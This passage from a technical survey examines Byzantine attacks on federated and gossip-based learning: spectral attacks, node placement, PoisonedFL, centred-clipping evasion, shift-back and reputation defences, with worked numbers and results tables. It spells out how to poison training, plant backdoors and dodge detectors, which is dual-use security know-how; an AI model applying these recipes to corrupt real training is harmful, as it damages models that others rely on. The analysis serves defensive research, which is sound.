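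To derive the attack, Gaucher and colleagues ask which disturbance today causes the most disagreement s rounds from now. The rounds in between shrink every pattern by its own factor. As s grows, the Fiedler vector outlasts all the others, and only the part of the disturbance that follows it still matters. The attackers therefore choose

aᵢ = vᵢ Σₖ vₖxₖ

where the sum runs over all honest agents and v has length 1. The sum measures how far apart the two sides already are, and in which direction. Multiplying by vᵢ pushes each agent further towards its own side, and pushes the agents farthest from the cut hardest.

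Suppose the agents in the left triangle hold 0 and those in the right triangle hold 1. Dissensus pushes only the two bridge agents apart, because the other four agree with their neighbours. Spectral Heterogeneity is designed to push all six outwards.

Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity can push the same agent in opposite directions. Suppose the left bridge agent has already moved to −0.2. The two other left agents are still at 0, above their neighbours' average, so Dissensus pushes them up, towards the right triangle. This increases the disagreement inside the left triangle but narrows the split between the triangles. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes all three left agents down.

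This attack requires more knowledge, because the attacker must know every link between honest agents to compute v and every honest model to compute the sum. If all agents are connected to each other with equal weights, the attack loses its particular advantage, because all patterns of disagreement then shrink at the same rate and the network has no weakest connection.

### Getting each message past the filter

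The attacker must also choose how far to push in that direction. For each honest receiver, Gaucher and colleagues search for the size ζᵢ that moves the receiver's update farthest from the honest update.

In the earlier example of two triangles at 0 and 1, suppose every honest agent has one Byzantine neighbour and uses distance-based trimming with b = 1. The left bridge agent receives two honest values of 0 and one of 1. The attacker can therefore send it a value almost as far away as 1, but in the opposite direction, without being trimmed. If the attacker sends −0.99, the agent discards the honest 1 and moves away from the other triangle.

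The other two left agents receive only 0s from honest neighbours and would discard any other value the attacker sent. Their limit is therefore zero, so in this round the attacker can't make the pushes that Spectral Heterogeneity prescribes for them. An attacker who used the same push size for all six agents would either forgo most of the possible push on the bridge agents or have the false messages to the other four discarded.

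The search measures how far the update moves but not in which direction, so it can choose a message that works against the attacker. Suppose the left bridge agent is at −0.2 and the attacker wants to push another left agent down from 0. That agent's honest neighbours are at 0 and −0.2. If the attacker sends −0.1, the agent discards the honest −0.2 and keeps −0.1, so it moves down less than it would have without the attack. The search still scores this message higher than a very low one, which the agent would discard with no effect on its update. A search that counted only movement in the chosen direction might produce a stronger attack.

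With separate sizes, the pushes no longer have to cancel across the network, so an attack designed to create disagreement may also shift the honest average.

### How the attacks did in tests

In experiments presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, Gaucher and colleagues compared Spectral Heterogeneity with Dissensus and two attacks originally built for servers, Baruch and colleagues' small shift and Xie and colleagues' reversed average. They adapted the server attacks to start from each receiver's own model and to use the same search for attack size, so all four had a chance to get past the filter.

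They tested four defences: distance-based trimming, the clipping method of He and colleagues with its practical rule for the radius, Iterative Outlier Scissors, and their own method, CS₊. Iterative Outlier Scissors removes outlying models step by step. CS₊ shortens long differences to the length of the 2b-th longest when all weights are 1. None of the four was the coordinate-wise trimmed mean.

| Task | Honest agents | Network among honest agents | Byzantine neighbours per honest agent | Rounds |
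|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 | two groups of 13 | 1 to 11 | 300 |
| Averaging | 26 | two groups of 13 | varied | 100 |
| CIFAR10 | 16 | two groups of 8 | 1 (the settings table gives 3) | 5,000 |
| MNIST | 20 | random links | 4 (the settings table gives 3) | 200 (the settings table gives 300) |
| Averaging | 20 | random links | 4 | 100 |

On MNIST with two groups, Spectral Heterogeneity disrupted distance-based trimming, He and colleagues' clipping and Iterative Outlier Scissors more than Dissensus or the small shift did. CS₊ was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that on such an easy learning task, network connectivity is the main limit on robustness, which favours an attack aimed at the connection between the groups.

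However, the network was fairly dense. Every honest agent heard 20 of the 25 other honest agents, 12 in its own group and 8 in the other. The Fiedler vector is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, with an eigenvalue of 16. The next eigenvalue is about 17.1 by the formula in the paper's appendix, so gossip removes the split only slightly more slowly than some other patterns of disagreement.

Long-range planning probably explains only part of the attack's success. Each agent drew its own random mix of digits, so the ways it differed from its neighbours were mostly particular to it. Dissensus enlarged those individual differences, whereas Spectral Heterogeneity pushed all 13 members of a group in the same direction. An agent that moves with its group isn't corrected by the other members. Two groups joined by a single link would be a better test of whether long-range planning helps.

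In the averaging tests with two groups, the agents started with five-dimensional vectors whose first coordinate was centred on +5 in one group and −5 in the other, with the other coordinates centred on zero. These starting values follow the Fiedler vector almost perfectly, so Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity push in nearly the same direction at first. This makes the tests useful for comparing defences but less useful for comparing these two attacks.

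The CIFAR10 test used two groups of eight agents, with each agent linked to six members of the other group. Training loss and test accuracy didn't always move together, particularly under Spectral Heterogeneity and Dissensus. This is likely because these attacks keep the models different from one another without making any one of them bad. The agents' data were also fairly similar, so each agent could probably still learn most of the task. Someone who tested only the accuracy of individual models could miss the attack.

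For the random networks, Gaucher and colleagues varied the chance of a link between any two honest agents from about a quarter to 1. This changes the connectivity but not the number of Byzantine neighbours, so one can separate the two causes of failure.

Each training experiment used only one random seed, and each averaging experiment used six. The ranking of attacks on MNIST is consistent with the theory but is based on single runs.

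He and colleagues had earlier tested Dissensus against their own clipping method, with ε = 1.5 and up to three attackers near the connection between two groups. The models got much worse as the attackers' weight increased. Under the heaviest attack, the average of all the models was less accurate than each group's average, which suggests that the groups had settled on different solutions.

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) also tests against Dissensus, but notes that the attack suits networks with fixed links because it exploits the structure of the gossip update. Earlier work built test networks by generating the honest part first and then attaching Byzantine agents to it, whereas this paper starts with a random network and makes some of its agents Byzantine.

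### Which agents to corrupt

All of these attacks take the attackers' positions as given. Gaucher and colleagues left open which agents an attacker should corrupt to gain the most influence. Links between Byzantine agents don't help the attackers, as *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* points out, because omniscient attackers already share everything they know. On a ring of 20 agents, four adjacent attackers have only two honest neighbours in total, while four evenly spaced attackers have eight.

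A single attacker in the right place can make the correct average impossible to find. He et al. describe two large groups, A and B, joined by one link, with one Byzantine agent that also has a link to each group. Everyone in A holds 0. If B also holds 0, the attacker pretends to be the gateway to a third group whose members all hold 1. If B holds 1, the attacker pretends that the third group holds 0. In both cases, A hears from one group at 0 and another at 1 and cannot tell which is real. But the correct average is 0 if B holds 0, and 0.5 if B holds 1.

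Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, turned the choice of positions into an optimisation problem. The attacker knows the network, may corrupt m agents before training starts, and can't change them later. The study derives its score for plain averaging, where false information spreads in a simple way. If W is the matrix of gossip weights, the entry (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ is the weight with which agent k's value reaches agent i after t rounds. The score adds up these weights:

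Φ = (1/|H|) Σᵢ Σₖ [ (W¹)ᵢₖ + (W²)ᵢₖ + … + (Wᵀ)ᵢₖ ]

Here i indexes the honest agents and k the Byzantine ones, |H| is the number of honest agents, and T is the number of rounds. The score is the average honest agent's total exposure to the attackers, and computing it requires no training.

Choosing the best agents one by one can give a worse set than choosing them together. Suppose an attacker corrupts two of the six agents in the two-triangle network, and the score covers a single round. The study gives each link a weight of 1/(1 + the larger number of links at its two ends), which is 1/4 for links that touch a bridge agent and 1/3 for the others. The bridge agents have the most links, but corrupting both gives a score of only 0.25, because the link between them reaches no honest agent. Corrupting one bridge agent and an ordinary agent in the other triangle gives 0.33.

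With 50 agents, there are too many possible sets to try them all. Gabrielli and Tolomei add the agent that raises the score most, repeat until they have m, and then swap single agents in and out as long as that raises the score. They tested this with 5 Byzantine agents among 50, for 30 rounds on MNIST, on six kinds of network with an average of four to five links per agent. The Byzantine agents added a constant to their models in one attack, and in the other trained a backdoor into them by mislabelling marked images. The table gives results for four of the networks, averaged over five runs.

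| Network | Accuracy lost (points): random agents | Most-linked agents | Best by score, after swaps | Backdoor success (%): random agents | Most-linked agents | Best by score, after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 49.6 | 59.5 |
| Dense core, thin periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 20.8 | 17.0 | 50.4 | 60.6 |
| Links between nearby points | 15.2 | 15.3 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
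| Ring of small groups | 18.2 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 44.0 |

Corrupting the most-linked agents works well on networks with hubs, but hardly better than corrupting agents at random on others. Choosing by score did well on every network. On a fifth network, an older method that spreads the attackers out produced a slightly more successful backdoor (46.0% against 45.3%). Position mattered most for backdoors on networks with hubs or a core, where choosing the attackers' positions well roughly tripled the success rate. Backdoors fade within a few steps of their source, so attackers have to be close to many honest agents.

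The score assumes plain averaging, but Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested it against one robust rule, BALANCE, published in 2024. Under BALANCE, an agent accepts a neighbour's model only if that model is close enough to its own, and the limit tightens as training goes on. In networks of 20 agents, Gabrielli and Tolomei first put the 4 Byzantine agents where the original BALANCE tests had put them. Moving them to positions chosen by score raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring, so the original tests had made BALANCE look much safer than it was.

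This is strong evidence that attackers' positions matter under a robust rule, but not that the score finds the worst positions for trimming. Under plain averaging, the influence of several attackers adds up, so spreading them out helps the attack. Under trimming, b attackers around one agent have limited influence, but b + 1 can steer it anywhere if it trusts its neighbours enough. Attackers may therefore do better to crowd around one agent, because the captured agent is honest and its neighbours have no particular reason to distrust it.

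Experiments by He and colleagues showed something similar on a ring of five honest agents. When each honest agent had two Byzantine neighbours, the trimmed mean sometimes withstood the attacks. Adding one more attacker to a single agent gave that agent more Byzantine neighbours than honest ones, and the trimmed mean then failed across the whole ring every time.

An operator who fears that attackers will choose their positions needs a larger trimming budget. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* explains that a limit on the number of Byzantine agents near any one honest agent is reasonable when attackers are placed at random. If they choose their positions, the limit has to equal their total number, which makes clipping much harsher and greatly reduces performance. For trimming on the 50-agent networks, this would mean discarding five values from each side when a typical agent has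 only four or five neighbours, so most agents would discard everything they receive and train alone.

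## What does an attacker gain by acting over many rounds?

Trimming limits how far an attacker can move the estimate in one round. But training takes thousands of rounds, and each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so shifts in the same direction add up.

Suppose a model has one parameter x, whose best value is 0. The honest gradient is 0.1x, the step size is 0.1, and the attackers add 1 to the server's estimate in every round. The first round moves x only from 0 to −0.1. After 100 rounds x has reached −6.3, and it settles at −10, where the honest gradient of −1 cancels the attack. If the attackers alternate between +1 and −1 instead, x never gets farther than 0.1 from its best value. Random noise in the estimate with a standard deviation of 1 typically leaves x only about 0.7 from its best value, because random errors mostly cancel.

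In general, a constant bias c moves the parameter by c/μ and raises the loss by c²/(2μ), where μ is the curvature of the loss (0.1 in the example). Flat directions are therefore the most vulnerable. On a network, gossip pulls the nodes back toward agreement, much as curvature pulls the parameter back toward the minimum. The look-ahead attack of Gaucher and colleagues targets the disagreement that gossip removes most slowly.

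The small shift used in the attack by Baruch and colleagues keeps nearly the same direction from round to round because the standard deviations among honest workers change slowly. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) found that the cosine similarity between consecutive shifts (1 means the same direction) averaged 0.94 over 6,250 rounds on CIFAR10. To test how much direction matters, they reversed the shift's sign every other round, and training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

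The Trim attack of Fang and colleagues stops pushing the model in a consistent direction late in training. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* tracked the attack on MNIST against the trimmed mean. For nearly 1,000 rounds, only about 10% of the signs in the false messages flipped from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. Later, more than 40% flipped each round, close to the 50% expected from random signs, and the model recovered. This is probably because the attack reverses the gradient, which keeps changing direction once the model is nearly trained.

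### Why a rule without memory keeps an error

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness isn't specific to one rule. Their theorem covers any algorithm whose output stays the same when the workers swap messages within a round, which includes the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and Bulyan. Let δ be the Byzantine share and σ the standard deviation of the honest gradient noise. For each such algorithm there is a problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least the order of

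δσ²/μ

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server, illustrated here with σ = 1, μ = 0.1 and δ = 24%. In the first, every worker is honest. Most gradients are 0.1x, but one in 25 is 0.1x − 5, so the average gradient is 0.1x − 0.2 and the best x is 2. In the second, the honest gradient is always 0.1x, so the best x is 0, but the Byzantine workers send 0.1x − 5 exactly as often as it occurs by chance in the first. The server receives the same collection of numbers in both situations, so it can't tell whether the best x is 2 or 0.

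The argument needs enough attackers to supply the unusual values in every round. For 1,000 rounds at these settings, the theorem requires at least 132 workers. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the attack causes a lasting error, which becomes very large only when the loss is very flat. They did not prove divergence, though they sometimes use the term.

A server that records who sent what can tell whether an unusual value occurs by chance or is faked by attackers. If it occurs by chance, each honest worker sends it about 4 times in 100 rounds. If attackers are faking it, each attacker sends it about 17 times and no other worker sends it. These records are useless if the attacker can corrupt different workers in every round, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound then applies to every algorithm.

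### Momentum and centred clipping

The simplest form of memory is momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) gᵢ(t) + β mᵢ(t−1)

If the noise is independent from round to round and the model moves slowly, β = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation of the honest messages to about 23% of its value without averaging, and β = 0.99 reduces it to about 7%. Averaging doesn't shrink a constant shift, so an attacker who wants to stay within one standard deviation of the honest average has to reduce the shift by the same factor.

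Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with centred clipping, which shortens any message farther than τ from its centre, the server's previous estimate v:

new estimate = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

If 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine and τ = 1, the attackers can move the estimate at most 0.2 from where it would be if they had sent v.

The formal guarantee for this rule is loose. It covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, and at 10% it allows a squared error of 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest messages. Results were more encouraging in tests on CIFAR10 with 25 workers, where momentum generally improved every rule and centred clipping did best in almost all the experiments, including those with the small shift and the reversed average.

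### Aiming at the centre of the clipping

Özfatura and colleagues argue that those results gave a false sense of security. The older attacks start from the current honest average, but the server clips around its own previous estimate, so part of what remains after clipping is an honest update. An attacker who starts from the server's previous estimate instead can use the full clipping radius τ for the malicious push.

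Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, takes three steps in each round:

1. Choose a target between the server's previous estimate and the current honest average. The default is nine-tenths of the way towards the previous estimate.
2. Take a vector of all ones, subtract the part that points along the target, and scale the remainder to length 1.
3. Add the result to the server's previous estimate and send it from every Byzantine worker.

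In two dimensions, if the target and the previous estimate are both (2, 0), the attackers send (2, 1), which the server doesn't shorten when τ = 1. Suppose 20 honest workers keep sending (2, 0) and 5 attackers repeat the procedure. The estimate's second coordinate then settles at about 0.25, and the model drifts sideways in every round. The direction of this drift hardly changes, because the target changes slowly. Momentum makes the target even steadier, so it helps the attackers as well as the defence.

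The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR10, in per cent, averaged over five runs. Five of the 25 clients were malicious, and all clients had similar data.

| Rule | β | Small shift | Reversed average | Relocated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 0 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 22.8 |
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 0.9 | 80.1 | 86.3 | 46.2 |
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 0.99 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 48.9 |
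| Trimmed mean | 0 | 49.6 | 85.0 | 60.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | 71.8 | 85.4 | 61.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.99 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 65.9 |

Strong momentum almost neutralises the small shift, whose size depends on the spread of the honest messages. It does much less against the relocated attack, whose length stays at 1 however close together those messages are. Özfatura and colleagues also tried lengths of 10 and 100. The greater lengths made no difference against centred clipping, which shortens a message without changing its direction. They made the attack on the trimmed mean considerably stronger, as one would expect because the trimmed mean is monotone in each coordinate.

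The attacker needs little information. The attack was still quite effective when its target was the server's previous estimate, which every worker can recover from successive models. When workers used no momentum, a single attacker among 25 clients reduced accuracy under centred clipping to 60.4%, compared with 83.2% under the trimmed mean. With momentum of β = 0.9, accuracy under centred clipping rose to 85.4%.

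(Some of the other results say little about the attack. With τ = 0.1, dissimilar data and strong momentum, centred clipping failed to train properly even when every client was honest.)

They propose moving the centre during the round. The server sorts clients by how closely their messages align with the centre, forms small groups that mix aligned and unaligned clients, and clips one group's average at a time, updating the centre after each. Attackers who all send similar messages mostly end up in different groups, and they can't predict which centre the server will use for their groups. With β = 0.9, accuracy came close to the level without an attack. But the experiments reused the earlier attacks, none of which was designed for a moving centre.

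### One direction for the whole run

*Multi-Round Consistency* takes accumulation furthest. Its attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random sign for every parameter before training starts, independently of the data, and keeps those signs until the end. The attack works because moving a neural network's parameters far enough in almost any random direction reduces its accuracy to chance.

The attacker sees only the models that the server sends out and doesn't know the rule the server uses to combine updates. To make its false updates look plausible, it estimates how large honest changes are in each parameter by subtracting its own last message, suitably scaled, from the server's last step. The overall length of the false updates starts at eight times that of the server's last step.

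The attacker then checks whether the messages are getting through by comparing the model's movement over the past 50 rounds with the chosen signs. If the server had filtered everything out, about half the signs would match by chance. The attacker reduces the multiplier by 30% unless the number of matches is significantly higher than chance at the 1% level. For a model with a million parameters, a match rate of about 50.12% is enough, so even a very small effect counts as success.

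The experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of all clients taking part in each round. The table gives the percentage of test examples that a model trained with the trimmed mean got wrong.

| Dataset | No attack | Strongest of seven other attacks | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.1 | 11.3 | 88.7 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 15.4 | 28.3 | 85.4 |
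| Purchase | 8.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR10 | 34.7 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| FEMNIST | 25.6 | 41.5 | 75.2 |

Five of the seven rival attacks could read every genuine client's update, and two of those also knew the rule. No attack can push further in a single round than the Trim attack, so most of the difference probably comes from keeping the same direction across rounds. On Purchase, however, the Trim attack did more harm. The share of fake clients is also far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones, and the multi-round attack weakened as that share fell towards 1%.

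A server could also try to detect attackers by looking for clients whose updates keep the same signs for many rounds. *Multi-Round Consistency* tested such a detector. The attackers evaded it by flipping a small random portion of the signs each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

### Copying an honest worker

When honest workers' data differ, an attacker can push training in a consistent direction by copying one of them. In the mimic attack, every Byzantine worker copies the messages of the same honest worker, so that honest worker's data count several times.

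In the earlier example, seven workers have data that favour parameter values of 1 to 7. If two attackers copy the worker that favours 7, the trimmed mean with b = 2 cuts 1, 2 and two of the three 7s, and training settles at 5 instead of 4, the largest shift possible. If they copy the worker that favours 5, training settles at only 4.4. In a large model no single worker is extreme in every parameter, so copying usually achieves less than the maximum shift.

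When attackers copy an honest worker's messages, no filter can reject the copies based on their contents without also rejecting that worker. Krum may even select the copies because they are identical, and the server could end up training on one worker's data. Momentum doesn't help the defence, because averaging over rounds doesn't remove a lasting difference in data. It also makes copying easier. With β = 0.99, only 1% of each honest message is new, so an attacker who sees the message a round late can still send a nearly identical copy.

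If all workers have similar data, the copied worker's errors point in a new direction each round and mostly cancel. Averaging messages in small random groups before trimming also dilutes the copies.

### Learning a strategy

PoisonedFL responds to feedback, but only by making its messages smaller. An attacker could instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. The state is the current model, the action is the set of false messages, and the reward is the damage by the end of training. The attacker can't practise on the real server, but an attacker who knows the rule and has the corrupted workers' data can practise on a simulation of the training.

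Planning helps the attacker because the push that does the most harm in one round may not do the most harm over the whole run. Suppose a rule limits the length of the push, so the attacker must choose between a steep direction with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0.01. With a bias of 1 and a step size of 0.1, one round in the steep direction raises the loss by 0.005, a hundred times more than in the flat one. After several thousand rounds of pushing, the total increase in loss is 0.5 in the steep direction and 50 in the flat one.

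A learned policy is only as good as the simulation it is trained in, which will be poor if the honest workers' data are unlike the attacker's. The attacker also has less to learn against the trimmed mean, because the largest possible push in each coordinate is already known and learning can improve only its direction and timing.

### Rounds in which attackers are the majority

When a server samples only a few clients per round, attackers who are a minority overall can sometimes be a majority of the sample. If 5 of 20 clients are Byzantine and the server picks 4 at random, at least 3 are Byzantine in 3.2% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the probability that this happens at least once is about 96%.

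A single round in which Byzantine workers send most of the messages can undo all the earlier rounds, and no trimming budget can prevent it. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, test this with an attack called shift-back. The Byzantine workers follow the algorithm honestly until they have a majority in a round, then send the message that returns the model to its starting point. If training has moved a parameter from 0 to 10 and the step size is 0.1, that message is 100.

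Malinovsky and colleagues' answer is to limit what any round can change. In most rounds, workers send the difference between their gradients at the new model and at the previous one, and the server adds the combined differences to a running estimate. It first shortens each difference to at most

α ‖x(t+1) − x(t)‖

where x(t) is the model in round t and α is a constant. This limit suits honest workers, because on a smooth loss the gradient changes little when the model moves little. If the last step had length 0.01 and α = 10, the server would shorten a message of length 100 to 0.1.

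Small errors could still build up in the running estimate, so the server replaces the estimate at random intervals with one computed from full gradients. It doesn't clip in those rounds, so it needs a sample large enough to keep the attackers in the minority. Malinovsky and colleagues proved that the method converges even if the server samples only one client in the ordinary rounds. They also suggest adding clipping to other robust methods, but support this only with experiments.

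The full method may be poorly suited to neural networks. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues argue in *Bant* that techniques based on gradient differences converge only moderately well in deep learning and tend to overfit.

### Reputation, and whether good behaviour pays

Shift-back attackers have a perfect record until the round in which they attack. This is a problem for defences that give each participant a reputation, and its severity depends on what the reputation measures and how long it lasts.

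Huang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds*, designed such a defence for networks. In their algorithm, A-RepC, agent i keeps a penalty score for each neighbour j:

Lᵢⱼ(t) = λ Lᵢⱼ(t−1) + dᵢⱼ(t)

Here dᵢⱼ is the largest coordinate-wise difference between j's message and the median of all the messages i received. The factor λ is below 1, so older deviations count for less. Neighbours with higher scores get less weight, and those with high enough scores get none. The agent then moves part of the way towards the weighted average. It needs no trimming budget, but most of its neighbours must be honest.

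A-RepC was tested on ten networked devices, six of them Byzantine. Two sent random values. The other four echoed each receiver's last message back to it, except in every tenth round, when they added 100 to one coordinate. A rival method, WLA, gives higher scores to neighbours whose values are closer to the receiver's own, so the echoes scored highest. These four attackers had the largest weights early on and lost them only slowly. WLA, W-MSR and an older reputation method all diverged, while A-RepC converged close to the initial average. The comparison with W-MSR is unfair because W-MSR was set to tolerate one Byzantine neighbour and one device had two.

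The echo attack exploits WLA's reference point, but A-RepC compares messages with a median. Suppose one better-informed attacker joins four honest agents that all hear one another and have agreed on 0. With the settings from the test, the attacker loses all weight when its score reaches 167.

A first strike of 100 gives the attacker a score of 100 and a weight of 10%, so the strike moves each agent by 3. Ten rounds later the score has decayed to 71, and the next strike raises it to 171 and has no effect. The best single strike from a clean record moves the agents by about 3.1. Good behaviour can't push the score below zero, so an attacker with a clean record gains nothing by behaving honestly for a thousand rounds first.

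The attacker does better by always sending a value 2.8 above what the agents hold. Its score then levels off at about 83, and it keeps a weight of 12.5%. This moves every agent by about 0.1 per round, or about 100 over 1,000 rounds, while the agents stay in perfect agreement. Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it bounds the disagreement between honest agents and limits a shared drift only through an assumed bound on the size of Byzantine messages. Under W-MSR with a budget of 1, the agents would discard the attacker's value every time and stay at 0.

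If there is a server, it can judge updates by their results. In *Bant*, the server holds a small set of trial data and gives each worker a trust score based on how much its gradient reduces the loss on that data. The score is a running average so that an honest worker can survive an occasional bad gradient. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that this also lets Byzantine workers keep their weight while they attack. If each round's result counts for 10% of the score, a worker that turns malicious still has 35% of its old score after ten rounds.

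Their server therefore ignores any gradient that would raise the trial loss, whatever the sender's score. This should stop a shift-back message even when every sampled worker is Byzantine, if the trial data resemble the workers' data. A second version, AutoBant, keeps no scores from earlier rounds and chooses the weights each round to minimise the trial loss.

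## Do adaptive attacks do more harm than fixed-bias attacks?

An attacker who knows everything can still choose to send a constant value, so the best adaptive attack is never weaker than the best fixed one. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to call Byzantine participants the worst case, since a Byzantine device could send anything that another faulty device might. But the argument doesn't show how much more harm, if any, the best adaptive attack does. It also applies only to the best attack of each type, so a particular adaptive attack may well do less harm than a constant value.

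### Five simple attacks

Most experiments use attacks from a short list. In the table, μ is the average of the honest messages, and the attacker chooses the numbers c, m, s and σ.

| Attack | Message | What the attacker needs from honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Constant value | c | nothing |
| Constant offset | μ + c | their average |
| Gaussian noise | a random draw from N(m, σ²) | nothing, or their average if m = μ |
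| Sign flip | −sμ, or −s times the attacker's own gradient | their average, or nothing |
| Copied message | s times one honest agent's message | that message |

The constant value and the constant offset are fixed-bias attacks, although the offset has to be added to μ. An attacker who can't see the honest messages can instead add c to the message it would have sent if it were honest. Sign flips and copies are at most half adaptive, because they can follow the honest agents' current values but don't depend on the aggregation rule.

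### Where a constant does as much harm as possible

This example again uses the seven workers whose data favour parameter values a = 1 to 7. Each worker's loss is (x − a)²/2, its gradient is x − a, and their average loss is lowest at x = 4. Two attackers join them, the server uses the trimmed mean with b = 2, and training starts at x = 10 with a step size of 0.1.

Suppose both attackers send a gradient of 1000 in every round. The server trims both values, along with the two lowest honest gradients, x − 7 and x − 6. The other five gradients average x − 3, so training stops at x = 3.

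An adaptive attacker trying to oppose progress sees that the honest gradients are lowering x and sends −1000 instead. The server now trims the two highest honest gradients, the remaining gradients average x − 5, and training stops at x = 5. The average of all the honest gradients would still lower x there, so the attacker never has a reason to change sign.

Both attacks leave the model 1 away from the optimum, and no attack can keep it farther away in the long run. Whatever the attackers send, even if they can see the honest values, the trimmed mean lies between x − 5 and x − 3. The model therefore always moves down when it is above 5 and up when it is below 3.

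| Both attackers send | Server's estimate at x = 10 | x ends at |
|---|---|---|
| (no attackers) | 6 | 4 |
| 1000 | 7 | 3 |
| −1000, to oppose progress | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| μ + 0.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Noise with a very large σ | 6 on average | about 4 |
| −μ | 5 | 4 |
| −5μ | 5 | 5 |
| A copy of the worker that favours 7 | 5 | 5 |

The offset of 0.5 moves the end point by only 0.2, because the false messages stay near the middle of the honest ones. Random noise pushes x up in some rounds and down in others, and typically leaves it about 0.16 from the optimum.

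Sending zeros slows the descent as much as the adaptive attack does until x reaches 7, but causes no lasting error. The plain sign flip, −μ, causes no lasting error either. When x is a small distance e above 4, the three surviving honest gradients add up to 3e and the two false ones to −2e. The total is still positive, so x keeps falling, about five times more slowly than without an attack. With −5μ, the false gradients add up to −10e and drive the model away from 4. In this example, a sign flip needs a factor above 1.5 to do lasting harm.

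The constant attack and the opposing attack produce equally bad final models, but the model takes a different path under each. After ten rounds, x is 5.4 under the constant attack, 6.1 without attackers and 6.7 under the opposing attack. The constant attack speeds up the descent at first, and around round 18 the model passes almost exactly through the optimum before it settles at 3. An experimenter who reports only the best round of each run would therefore find no damage from the constant attack and full damage from the opposing one.

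Work on online learning, where an agent has to act while it learns, usually measures regret, the total extra loss over all rounds compared with the best choice. An algorithm has learned successfully if its regret grows sublinearly, meaning that the average extra loss per round tends to zero. Over the first 100 rounds, the average honest worker's regret is 95 without attackers, 109 under the constant attack and 166 under the opposing attack. After that, each attack adds 0.5 per round for as long as training continues, so regret grows linearly.

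But the regret depends on whose losses it counts. Liu, Tang and Mei (2025), in *Zeroth-order Algorithms for Distributed Online Optimization against Byzantine Edge Attacks*, point out that two earlier guarantees for networks under attack give the honest agents' losses unequal weights, which are generally unknown. Such weighting can hide an attack's whole effect. In the example, x = 3 is the best value for workers 1 to 5 alone, so the constant attack causes no lasting regret if the other two workers have zero weight.

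### A fixed direction against directions that adapt

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* comes closest to comparing the two kinds of attack directly. It uses 20 agents, all connected to one another, and varies the share that are Byzantine. The honest agents try to agree on the average of their starting values, each a set of five random numbers. Gossip runs for 30 rounds, and the results are averages over 200 random starts.

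All three attacks add a push to the receiver's own value. Consensus uses the same direction for every receiver and every round, while Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity compute the direction from the current honest values. The attackers choose the length of the push to suit the filter. Against distance-based trimming, they keep each message just close enough to avoid removal, and against clipping, they make the push arbitrarily long.

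Consensus and Spectral Heterogeneity did much more damage than Dissensus. Consensus never changed its direction, while Dissensus recalculated its direction in every round. However, Consensus isn't a pure fixed-bias attack, because its starting point and length both depend on the honest values, so the test compares only fixed and recalculated directions.

The result makes sense for this task because an agent's error has two parts, its disagreement with the other honest agents and the shift of their common average. In a fully connected network, gossip quickly removes disagreement, but agents that only average cannot undo a shift. Dissensus tries to increase disagreement, while a fixed-bias attack puts its whole effect into the shift. In the nine-agent example with two attackers, pushing everyone the same way also did more harm than splitting the group. In training, each agent's own data would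 pull against the shift, so the difference between the attacks might be smaller.

The success of Spectral Heterogeneity is harder to explain, because a fully connected network has no slowest pattern of disagreement for it to exploit. It may succeed because of its scaling, which gives each agent the largest push the filter allows and leaves the pattern to determine only the sign. If the pattern has more positive than negative entries, most agents move the same way and the average shifts, much as it does under Consensus.

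The attack's direction hardly mattered against clipping with a single threshold for the whole network. That rule performed about equally well under all the attacks, and no better when the Byzantine agents harmlessly sent each receiver its own value back.

A sparser network gave a different result. Fifteen honest agents formed a grid that wraps around at the edges, a sixteenth was linked to all of them, and each honest agent had two Byzantine neighbours. Only Spectral Heterogeneity disrupted the clipping rule of He and colleagues. The fixed-direction attack did not, which suggests that knowledge of the network helps an attacker when the network has weak connections. Gaucher and colleagues later found Spectral Heterogeneity strongest in tests that didn't include a fixed-direction attack, so those tests can't confirm this explanation.

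None of these tests used the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. The best comparison for that rule is still the one with PoisonedFL, which beat its rivals on four of five datasets. PoisonedFL keeps the signs of its messages fixed and adapts only their size. In both comparisons, an attack with a fixed direction and an adaptive size did very well.

### Studies that tested only simple attacks

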